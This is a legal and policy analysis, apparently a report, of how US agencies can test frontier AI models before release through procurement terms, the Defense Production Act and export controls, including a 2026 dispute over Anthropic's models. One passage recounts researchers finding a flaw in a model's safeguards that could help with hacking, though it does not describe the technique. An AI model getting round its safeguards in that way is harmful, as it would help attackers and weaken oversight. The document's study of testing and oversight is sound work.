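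Lying about a test is riskier than refusing one. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly bills the government after faking a test that mattered to the purchase can owe three times the government's losses, plus penalties. An agency can also bar a dishonest contractor from new federal contracts, usually for no more than three years. A bar is a serious threat to a company that depends on federal business but has little effect on one that has never sought any.

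### The White House's instructions to agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, sets rules for agencies that buy AI. Its director, Russell Vought, issued the main ones in a memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025). Under the memorandum, agencies evaluating proposals "must, to the greatest extent practicable, test proposed solutions" to learn what an AI system can and can't do.

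Testing continues after the agency has chosen a supplier. The contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter, on these terms:

- The agency uses its own test data, which the vendor should not be able to see.
- The vendor must provide the "access and time necessary" for an independent evaluation.
- The agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but it must watch closely and get results detailed enough for someone to verify or repeat, if practicable.
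- The contract must describe how the vendor tests its own product.

Agreements with vendors therefore give an agency much of what a regulator would get from an access order or a test order. Vought also encouraged agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before deploying a new version. That requirement would work like a release hold limited to the version the agency uses.

The evaluations are meant to show whether a system is "fit for purpose", meaning the agency's own purpose. A benefits office would want to know whether a chatbot summarises claims accurately, but has little reason to test whether it could design a pathogen. Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction* says that a companion memorandum, M-25-21, calls for "pre-deployment testing" of high-impact AI, such as systems that help decide who gets a government service. But deployment there means the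 agency's own use of the system, which may come long after the public release.

Both memoranda instruct agencies, so a developer can't violate them. M-25-22 also doesn't cover the intelligence agencies or any AI that is part of a national security system, a category that includes many military uses. The buyers with the most reason to worry about dangerous capabilities can therefore set their own terms.

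The Advancing American AI Act, passed as part of the defence authorisation act for 2023, required OMB to find a way of keeping AI contracts in line with federal guidance. OMB did so through M-25-22 and chose the testing terms itself. The defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Defense Department to develop security standards for the companies that supply its AI models and a common way of assessing those models. These duties also fall on the government, and a developer takes on a share of them only by signing a contract.

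OMB issued more guidance in December 2025, after President Trump told agencies not to buy models with "ideological biases or social agendas". According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the guidance imposes documentation and disclosure duties on AI contractors. It mainly addresses political slant, and a politically neutral model could still be very good at hacking.

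### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which many other agencies buy. It spent much of 2026 writing a standard clause for purchases of large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots. The final version took effect on October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that under the clause, the government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments of the LLM". The assessments can cover "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government".

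The last phrase is broad enough to include tests of a model's hacking ability or its knowledge of biological weapons. An agency would still have to want such tests and know how to run them.

The earlier drafts suggest how an assessment might work. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required the contractor to supply tools for the government to run its own benchmarks automatically on the working system. According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), the June draft kept the government's right to test without warning. It also let the government withhold its benchmarks unless it cited biased AI as grounds for acting against the contractor. Keeping benchmarks secret makes the tests harder to game, as with the NSA's classified benchmark.

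Such tests would show the government little more about the model than a customer can see. Under the June draft, contractors would not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring. Automated benchmarks would also run on the working system, which has its safeguards on, unlike many of the versions developers have given CAISI.

GSA's final clause removes one obstacle to testing. AI companies' standard terms often forbid customers to probe a model's safeguards, but the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

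If an assessment goes badly, the government can "suspend use of the LLM at any time". The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. If the government ends an order because the contractor broke its terms, the contractor may have to pay for removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value. A leading AI company could easily afford the maximum of $500,000 on a $2 million order, and losing the government as a customer would probably cost it much more.

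Contractors must also report within seven days any material change that significantly weakens a model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful. These reports help an agency decide when to test again, though the change may already have reached users.

GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", which lets it depart from its normal purchasing rules before completing a formal rulemaking. GSA can also withdraw the clause, so agencies may not have the same testing rights in a year.

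### CAISI's agreement with GSA

Few agencies have staff who can test a frontier model properly. In March 2026 CAISI signed a memorandum of understanding to help GSA with evaluations for USAi, a platform where federal employees can try models from different companies before their agencies decide what to buy.

CAISI is to supply tools and advice on choosing benchmarks and interpreting the scores. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) also promises "methodological guidelines for pre-deployment assessments". "Pre-deployment" here means before an agency uses the system, as it does in OMB's memoranda. GSA described the aim as testing AI systems "before agencies use them in real-world settings".

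Neither announcement mentions any duty on developers, but the agreement could make refusing CAISI less useful to a company that wants federal customers. If agencies adopt CAISI's methods, a developer that refused CAISI might face similar tests when it tried to sell them a model. Those tests would come later, though, and the developer would probably not have to supply a version with reduced safeguards.

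### What the contract leaves out

A purchase condition binds the companies that sign the contract and, through it, some of their suppliers. GSA's clause applies when the government buys an AI product that will handle government data. It doesn't normally apply to a contractor's internal use of AI. The contractor must pass the terms on to subcontractors that handle government data, so a developer that runs its model for a reseller could be bound. But if a contractor downloads an open-weight model and runs it itself, the model's developer may not know about the contract.

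The version the government tests may also differ from the public one. In GSA's March draft, the assessments covered the system "as deployed and configured for government users". Anthropic's versions of Claude for national security customers, for example, refuse less often when handling classified material. Testing one of those might reveal more about the underlying model than testing the public version. But finding the government's version safe would be weaker evidence about the safety of a public version with different settings and tools.

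Even if a test showed that the public model was dangerous, the contract would let the agency suspend only its own use, and the developer could go on selling the model to everyone else. Officials could warn the NSA or the White House, and the developer might then delay the release, but no term in GSA's clause would require a delay.

Another weakness is that GSA's March draft did not tie the government's access to a new model's public release. It asked contractors to make a "reasonable effort" to give the government 30 days with a major new model before they withdrew the old one, so the new model could already be on public sale when the 30 days began.

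Insisting on testing is also not always practical for the government. Only a few companies sell the most capable models, and an agency that rejected all of them would have to use a less capable one.

### Products the government isn't buying

An agency could go much further and offer to buy a developer's chatbot only if the developer let CAISI test every frontier model it trained, including those it never planned to sell to the government, and delayed each release until the tests were finished. Federal buyers could also require sellers to join the voluntary framework under Order 14409. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that voluntary terms "have a way of migrating" into procurement standards and contracts.

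A company that objected to these conditions could argue that they violate section 3306 of title 41 of the U.S. Code, which allows civilian agencies to include restrictive conditions in a solicitation only to the extent that their needs or another law justify them. Before the agency awarded the contract, the company could protest to the Government Accountability Office or sue in the Court of Federal Claims.

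The agency's case for testing would be strongest for the next version of the model it was buying. Developers replace their models often, so an agency that depends on one has good reason to examine its successor early. It would be harder to justify testing a model that no federal employee would use. The agency might argue that a developer with poor control over one model is an unreliable supplier of others. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 give that argument some plausibility, but it would justify questions about the developer's security more easily than a government veto over its releases.

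The President could try to impose the condition on all contractors. The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 lets him set policies for an economical and efficient purchasing system, but courts have disagreed about how much power that gives him. In 1979 the D.C. Circuit accepted that President Carter could lower the government's costs by denying large contracts to companies that ignored his wage and price guidelines, and it upheld his order even though the guidelines covered the companies' whole businesses. In 2022 the Eleventh Circuit held that President Biden had probably exceeded his power under the Act when he required contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19.

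A rule requiring contractors to submit all their frontier models for testing would have a weaker link to the government's costs than Carter's guidelines did. The government would have a stronger argument if it tied the rule to the security of what it buys, but it would still struggle to justify including models it doesn't buy. The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which limits what the government can demand in exchange for a benefit, could also apply.

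### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A company that rejects a contract term normally loses only the sale. Anthropic's lawyer argued in court that the government can simply not buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The Pentagon went further after Anthropic refused to drop contractual bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under 41 U.S.C. 4713, which lets an agency refuse to contract with a supplier and keep its products out of other companies' work for the agency. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court reasoned that the department had acted because Anthropic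 rejected a "contract term that the Department deemed essential", not because of its views on AI regulation. In August a federal judge in California had ruled the other way on a parallel designation under a different statute, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record as "slim" and notes that officials had banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, "even if unrelated to the military". Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case on October 13. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The dispute was about how the military could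 use Claude, but a company that refused a testing term might reasonably fear similar treatment.

### A developer with no contract

The developer that refused CAISI sells nothing to the government, so no government contract requires it to allow testing. An agency could offer to buy its model on condition that CAISI test it first, but the developer would be as free to decline as it was to refuse CAISI. It could also refuse to let another company build the model into a product for a federal agency.

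The Pentagon could consider excluding the developer under section 4713. It would first have to find that someone might sabotage or otherwise manipulate the product to disrupt or spy on government systems, and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. A refusal to allow testing isn't evidence of sabotage, though officials might argue that they can't rule out sabotage without testing. If excluded, the developer could lose customers among defence contractors, who would have to keep its model out of their work for the Pentagon. It could still release the model to the public on schedule.

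## The Defense Production Act's information power

A developer can avoid procurement rules by selling nothing to the government. The Defense Production Act (DPA) is harder to avoid, because one of its sections lets the President demand information from any company, even one without a government contract. Congress passed the Act in September 1950 to help the Truman administration meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. Later administrations have used it for purposes ranging from missile production to baby formula deliveries, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In 2023 President Biden used it to make AI developers report the results of their safety tests.

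### What section 705 lets the President obtain

The information power is section 705 of the Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* (50 U.S.C. 4555). It applies to "any person", including companies, and lets the President:

- obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise";
- require reports, and make the person keep records;
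- inspect books, records and other writings, and also "premises or property";
- take sworn testimony.

The President can demand information under the DPA without suspecting anyone of breaking the law, but the information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer or enforce the Act or the regulations and orders issued under it. In 2003 Congress added that this power includes collecting information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

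The definition of national defence quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) is broad, and includes energy production, homeland security, space, and the protection of critical infrastructure. A model that can break into a power grid's control systems has an obvious connection to protecting infrastructure. The government could probably also argue that a model that helps people design pathogens is a matter of homeland security.

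Before the government can use this power, an authorized official must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. The second condition could be a problem if CAISI had already tested the model, but it is easy to meet if the developer turned CAISI away, since no agency would have any results.

Anyone who wilfully disobeys can face up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. The fine would be negligible for a frontier developer, but the risk of prison might worry the executive who decided to refuse. The government can also ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena, and under section 706 it can seek an injunction against someone who is violating the Act or is about to. A judge could therefore order a developer to answer before it launched a model, but couldn't use section 706 to delay the launch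 itself, because selling an untested model doesn't violate the Act.

A developer's secrets have better protection under section 705 than when the developer gives CAISI a model voluntarily. If the developer asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish or disclose the information unless the President decides that withholding it would harm the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule risks the same penalties as a company that refuses to answer.

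Presidents have delegated most of their DPA powers to agency heads. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that also runs export controls, usually conducts industrial studies.

### Biden's reporting requirement

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Secretary to require reports from companies developing or showing an intention to develop "dual-use foundation models", which were large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order also covered the owners of very large computing clusters.

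Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical definitions, three thresholds decided who had to report:

| What the company had | Threshold |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | More than 10^26 operations used in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations used in training |
| A computing cluster in one data centre | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second |

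An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A cluster at the threshold, running at its full theoretical speed, would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below that speed, so training would take longer. When Biden signed the order, outside estimates put even the largest released models below 10^26 operations, so he was mostly preparing for the next generation of models.

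A computing threshold is useful to a regulator because developers know before training starts roughly how much computing they will use, so nobody has to test a model to find out whether the rule applies. But computing is only a rough guide to danger. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations, and a fixed threshold would miss some of them.

A company above the threshold for models had to report its current and planned training, including how it protected the process from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how it secured them, how the model had performed in red-team tests, and what it had done to make the model safer.

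NIST was supposed to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies were to report any results they had on certain dangers, including whether the model could make biological weapons easier to develop, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself.

The Commerce Department began applying the requirement in late January 2024. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that companies had committed to certain categories of safety test but didn't yet have to follow a common standard. Two companies could therefore report on the same danger using tests of very different difficulty. Ben Buchanan, the White House's adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted to know that systems were safe before the public got them. But the order set no passing score, and a developer didn't have to wait for the government's reaction before releasing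 its model.

### Whether the order required any tests

Lawyers have described the order as going further than this. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) told clients that the order required red-teaming as well as reporting, and Ball and Frazier write that Biden used the DPA to require model testing.

In the first stage, before NIST issued its guidance, a company had to hand over the results of any tests it had conducted. A company that had conducted none had no results to report, so this stage was only a demand for information.

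Biden's order was less clear about whether companies would have to run tests once NIST issued its guidance. They would then have to report how any model they had developed performed in tests based on that guidance, which arguably required them to run those tests. NIST's guidance on the misuse of such models was still a draft when the order ended, so the Commerce Department never had to settle the question.

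On either reading, the developer did the testing. The order's reporting provisions did not give government testers the right to use a model, and they did not provide for delaying its release.

### The 2024 proposal for quarterly reports

BIS proposed a permanent version of the reporting requirement on September 11, 2024. It would have worked like this:

1. Each quarter, an American company would tell BIS if it had carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. Owners of large clusters would also notify BIS, although the proposal raised the network threshold to 300 gigabits per second.
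2. BIS would send the company questions about its training, its security, the ownership of the weights, its red-team results, and other matters of safety and reliability.
3. The company would have 30 days to answer, and seven days to answer any follow-up questions.

BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It planned to put the requirement in its existing regulations on industrial surveys, which shows that it saw the requirement as a survey of industry. It reasoned that the armed forces and their suppliers would come to depend on these models, so the government needed to know whether American companies could supply safe and reliable ones. This argument closely follows the sentence on industrial studies that Congress added to the Act in 2003.

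The schedule was not tied to releases, so a developer could have put a finished model on sale and sent BIS the test results weeks later. But BIS would have learned from notices of planned training runs that a powerful model was coming, perhaps months before it existed. Officials would have had time to ask for early access, though the proposal didn't entitle them to it.

BIS hadn't finalised the rule when President Trump took office on January 20, 2025. He rescinded Biden's order that day through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service notes. According to CIO Dive, he called the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome and harmful to AI innovation. The rescission didn't change section 705, so Trump or a later President could use it again. No court ruled on whether Biden had interpreted the section correctly.

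### The case for a broad reading

The best support for Biden's reporting requirement is BIS's long history of using section 705 to make companies answer detailed industrial surveys, including companies outside the arms industry. In 2011 it required telecommunications companies to report on foreign-made equipment and software in their networks, and on security incidents such as the discovery of unauthorised hardware. In early 2024 it surveyed companies about their use of older types of computer chips made in China.

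The surveys continue under Trump. In November 2026, the Pentagon and BIS announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities to find out what holds back 3D printing in defence production, according to Newsroom America. If BIS can ask a phone company about suspicious hardware, it can probably ask an AI developer for its own test results on hacking.

To order a test, the government would have to argue that the power to "require such reports" includes a report on how a model scores on a named test, even if the developer has never run it. Companies already have to count, sort and estimate to answer surveys, and running an automated test on a finished model may take less work than some surveys. The FTC could make a similar argument about special reports, but it would face the same difficulty, which is that compiling information differs from creating it. The President has the additional power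 to make companies keep records. He could require developers to record in a standard form every dangerous-capability test they run, which would at least make the existing results more useful.

To order access to a model, the government would rely on the word "property" in section 705, which allows inspection of property as well as papers. A model's weights belong to the developer. Reading billions of numbers would reveal very little, so a government lawyer could argue that the only sensible way to inspect a model is to use it. Testers could do this at the developer's offices, on its computers, without copying the weights, which would answer the objection that the government was seizing a trade secret.

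The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 memorandum, which sees promise in the DPA, supports part of this case.

### The case for a narrow reading

Ball and Frazier read the information power much more narrowly. The DPA's main powers are in Title I, which lets the President make companies accept and prioritize government contracts, and Title III, which offers loans, purchases and other financial help to expand production. They describe Title VII, which contains section 705, as a "potpourri" of provisions for administering the rest of the Act. They think section 705 is meant for finding weak points in supply chains that the country would need in a war. They argue that a President would struggle to find a clear basis in the Act for vetting a model with little direct connection to a defence effort or to the state of the industrial base.

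This objection is less convincing against reporting than against access. Congress expressly allowed studies of industry's ability to support the national defence, so the President doesn't need to point to a particular weapons programme or shortage. The Pentagon and other agencies now use frontier models, which makes the safety of those models a reasonable subject for such a study. The argument is harder to make for a model whose developer has no defence customers, though the government could reply that it needs to know about potential suppliers too.

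Ball and Frazier make a stronger argument when they say that compelled disclosure of a model doesn't fit neatly into any DPA authority. In section 705, "property" follows books, records, writings and premises, so a judge could conclude that Congress meant factories, machines and stocks of material, which an inspector can look at and count. Congress can also authorise testing separately, as it did when it let NIST's building investigators test a building's components as well as inspect records, whereas section 705 mentions only inspection.

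As first enacted, the DPA included a power to requisition property, which Truman's lawyers found too cumbersome to use in the steel crisis. Congress let it expire in 1953, along with powers over prices, wages and labour disputes, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. If the government used section 705 to demand a copy of a model's weights, the developer could argue that the government was trying to recover a power Congress gave up more than 70 years ago. An inspection at the developer's offices would be less open to this objection.

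Even a successful access claim might not give testers the version with reduced safeguards that they want, because Section 705 lets the President inspect property that exists, and such a version often doesn't exist until the developer prepares it. The developer could also invoke the major questions doctrine.

### Buying access by compulsion

The government could try Title I instead. Commerce could place a priority order for the use of an unreleased model, and the developer would have to accept the contract and serve the government first. Although formally a purchase, the order would in effect compel access to the model. The President would need to find the order necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence, and a test of whether a model threatens critical infrastructure could plausibly qualify.

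The Commerce Department's regulations give the developer some grounds to refuse a priority order. A supplier may normally reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, or for one it makes only for its own use if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. An unreleased model without safeguards seems to fit both exceptions. But the department can direct otherwise, so the Secretary could try to remove these exceptions for AI. The developer would then argue that the power to buy what the nation needs doesn't include forcing a company to sell an unfinished product.

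Title I is a poor basis for a release hold. To control a material's distribution in the civilian market, the President must find that it is "scarce and critical" and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption. Computing power may be scarce, but a finished model isn't, because it can be copied as often as the developer likes. Officials would be worried that too many people could get the model, not that there was a shortage of it.

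The most credible use of the DPA against the developer that refused CAISI is a survey. BIS could demand all the developer's existing test results before the launch, and refusing could ultimately lead to a prison term. An order to run new tests would be legally doubtful, and an order to give government testers access would be even more doubtful.

### Whether the Act is still in force

The DPA is in force in early December 2026, but most of it is due to expire on December 11. Congress has always attached an expiry date to the main powers and has renewed them at least 53 times. The recent renewals have been short:

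- The powers lapsed after September 30, 2025. In November Congress revived them until January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).
- In December 2025 the annual defence authorisation act moved the date to September 30, 2026.
- On September 2, 2026, Trump signed a temporary spending law that extended many programmes to December 11, as the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) records.

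The September law didn't touch the information power. Its section on the DPA only replaced one expiry date in the U.S. Code with another.

Another short extension of the DPA is likely but not certain. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported on November 30 that Congress had not yet passed a new spending measure. The administration had reportedly suggested one lasting until March 31, while some Democrats preferred February. A spending measure would renew the DPA only if Congress included a provision for it, as it did in September.

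If the Act lapsed again, it would be unclear whether the information power in section 705 survived. Under that section, the President keeps the power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". But Congress exempted only four sections of the Act from the expiry date, and section 705 is not one of them. The government would rely on the two-year clause, which would have little purpose if the power expired with the rest of the Act. A developer would reply that Congress listed the exceptions and left out section 705. It could add that the information must be needed to administer the Act, and that little would be left to administer once most of the Act had expired.

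A bill before the House, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), would extend the expiring powers for longer, to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but it had no companion bill in the Senate as of August. The bill would raise the maximum fine for refusing an information demand from $10,000 to $100,000 and bar the President from using the power to collect sensitive personal information. It would also limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, which would make it harder for the government to compel a developer to sell it access.

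The Congressional Research Service describes one provision of the bill that mentions AI. It would create a subcommittee on emerging technology to study how AI and other technologies affect activities essential to the national defence. The subcommittee could advise agencies on what to ask developers, but the Service describes no power to order a test.

### Two other emergency statutes

Ball and Frazier also dismiss the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the Communications Act of 1934, because both would require stretched interpretations that courts would probably reject. IEEPA lets the President investigate and block certain transactions after he declares a national emergency, but the threat must come at least substantially from abroad, and a foreign party must have some interest in the property involved. Biden's approach in 2023 reflected this limit. He relied on the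 DPA for reports from American developers, and in the White House's *House Document 118-75* (2023) he told Congress that he was also invoking IEEPA, under an existing emergency over malicious cyber activity, to deal with foreign customers who rented American computing power. IEEPA would give the President much less power over an American developer with American customers. If the developer had foreign customers, he might be able to block those sales and demand records about them, but export licensing is a more direct way to do that. The Supreme Court has also become less willing to find large powers in IEEPA, and in February 2026 it held that the statute doesn't authorise tariffs.

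The Communications Act fits even less well. Its Section 706 (47 U.S.C. 606) lets the President close or take over facilities for wire communication if he proclaims a war or a threat of war. He can do the same to radio stations in a wider range of emergencies. A government lawyer might argue that a data centre selling a chatbot over the internet is a wire communication facility. Winning that argument would let the President shut down the data centre, along with every older model and unrelated service that ran there. The government would owe the owner compensation, and the President still could not require the developer to run a test or prepare a model for government testers. The argument is weakest before release, when the developer has not yet connected the model to the public and there is no communication service to close.

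## Export controls as a way to stop a release

Export controls require American companies to get a licence before they give certain goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw two models it had just released. This was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The controls do not mention safety testing, but on the day Commerce lifted them, Anthropic promised officials more access to its future models before release.

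### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable was the public version, and its safeguards passed certain questions, including some on hacking and biology, to an older model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work.

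Anthropic had not refused to have the models tested. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get round Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None found a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks.

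On Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Effective immediately, the company needed a licence to give access to either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. Commerce threatened criminal charges if Anthropic disobeyed, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Within hours, Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone.

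The dispute was about a flaw that researchers at Amazon had found in Fable's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Rozenshtein relates that Sacks thought the flaw could help someone operate a cyber weapon and presented the export controls as a reluctant last resort. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and had exposed only minor weaknesses in software. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that other models the company later tested, including less capable ones and a competitor's, found the same weaknesses.

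Officials gave less detail. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked whether BIS had done the analysis itself, he pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). But Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may still have reported a real gap in them. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that NSA reviewers had also raised the concern, so it may have come mainly from the NSA.

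On June 26 Lutnick relaxed the order. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos to the organisations listed in an annex to his letter, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American institutions, some of them government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable stayed off the market. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

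The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. In a letter that Reuters saw, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. According to DW, he added that Commerce could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Customers regained access to Fable on July 1.

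### How a rule about foreigners removed the models for everyone

BIS runs most controls on civilian products with military uses through the Export Administration Regulations. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, everything in the United States and everything of American origin abroad is subject to them, with exceptions such as published software. But a company needs a licence only if another provision requires one, and for most products and countries none does.

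An export usually means sending an item out of the country. Under the regulations, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export". Foreign persons are, broadly, people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, and companies not incorporated in the United States. If a company in California shows controlled chip designs to an engineer from India who is on a temporary visa, it has exported the designs to India.

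Companies usually find out whether they need a licence by checking public lists of products, buyers and uses. With an is-informed letter, BIS can instead tell one company directly that it now needs a licence for a specific export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and has often followed them with public rules. Lutnick's letter of June 12, by contrast, covered every foreign person in the world.

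Anthropic could have complied by cutting off only foreign users, but it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It couldn't rely on users' locations, because the restriction covered foreigners in the United States but not Americans abroad. The letter took effect immediately and mistakes could have led to prosecution, so the company turned the models off for its American customers as well.

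Lutnick therefore caused a total shutdown without ordering one, because of how Anthropic signed up its customers. A developer that checked passports or residence permits, as banks check identity when people open accounts, could have kept selling to Americans.

### The two provisions Commerce cited

Lutnick relied on one regulation and one statute. The regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to its rules if there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will end up in a "military-intelligence end use" or with a military intelligence service. The rule covers only certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela.

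BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* defines a military-intelligence end use narrowly, as activities such as developing, operating or repairing certain military equipment for an intelligence service. Breaking into a foreign company's network doesn't obviously fit. The government has a better argument about who might get the model. Russian military intelligence would presumably like to use Fable, and it could open an account through a front company in Germany or Brazil. If any foreign customer might be a front, a worldwide licence requirement becomes easier to justify.

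That argument could apply to almost any useful software, though, because a foreign intelligence service could get it through a front company in the same way. A spy could also use a front company in Delaware, which Lutnick's order didn't cover. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using this regulation to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

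Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, directs the Commerce Secretary to control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. It allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", which is almost exactly what an is-informed letter does.

But the Secretary may use section 4817(b)(1) only for technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", according to FindLaw's text of the statute. Subsection (a) requires the President to set up an interagency process to identify these technologies, with a period for public comment. Fable had been on sale for three days when the letter arrived. On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the process and, if not, on what basis it could skip that step (Office of Rep. Liccardo's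 *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

Kessler told the House committee in July that no review by other agencies was necessary. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS doesn't need their formal agreement to send an is-informed letter. He may well be right about letters in general, including those under section 744.22(b). But his answer doesn't cover section 4817, where the missing step is identifying the technology. Commerce would have a stronger legal position if it relied on the regulation alone.

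Section 4817 also bars the Secretary from using it to control technology "described in section 1702(b)", a provision of sanctions law that protects, among other things, the free flow of "informational materials" such as books and films. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats this protection as a limit on sanctions that the export regulations lack. The regulations may lack it, but Congress included it in section 4817, the statute that Lutnick cited. If a court decided that a model or its answers were informational materials, Lutnick would have difficulty using the section to control them.

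### What Anthropic was supposed to be exporting

Even with a valid reason to require licences, Commerce can require one only for an export. When a company sells access to a model over the internet, the export could be the model's weights, its answers or the use of the model itself.

Export controls apply most clearly to a model's weights, because the weights are the technology itself. If Anthropic sent the weights of Fable to a laboratory in Beijing, that would clearly be an export. In January 2025, the Biden administration added the weights of some advanced models to the export control list. The Trump administration said that May it would rescind the rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can still notify a company by letter that it needs a licence to export an unlisted item.

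Ordinary customers never receive the weights, only the model's answers. A licence requirement for weights would therefore mainly restrict a developer's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warns that it could shut out the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. The requirement could also affect a developer that keeps copies of the model in foreign data centres to serve customers there, because those copies have left the country. But the developer could serve the same customers from the United States.

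The government could plausibly argue that some of a model's answers are controlled exports. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. If Fable gave a foreigner detailed instructions for building such a tool, Anthropic might have exported technology. That theory would cover dangerous answers, but not the essays and spreadsheets that most people use chatbots for. To ban all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't prevent dangerous answers, the factual question the two sides disputed. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick's letter didn't identify any controlled item that the models would help someone develop or use.

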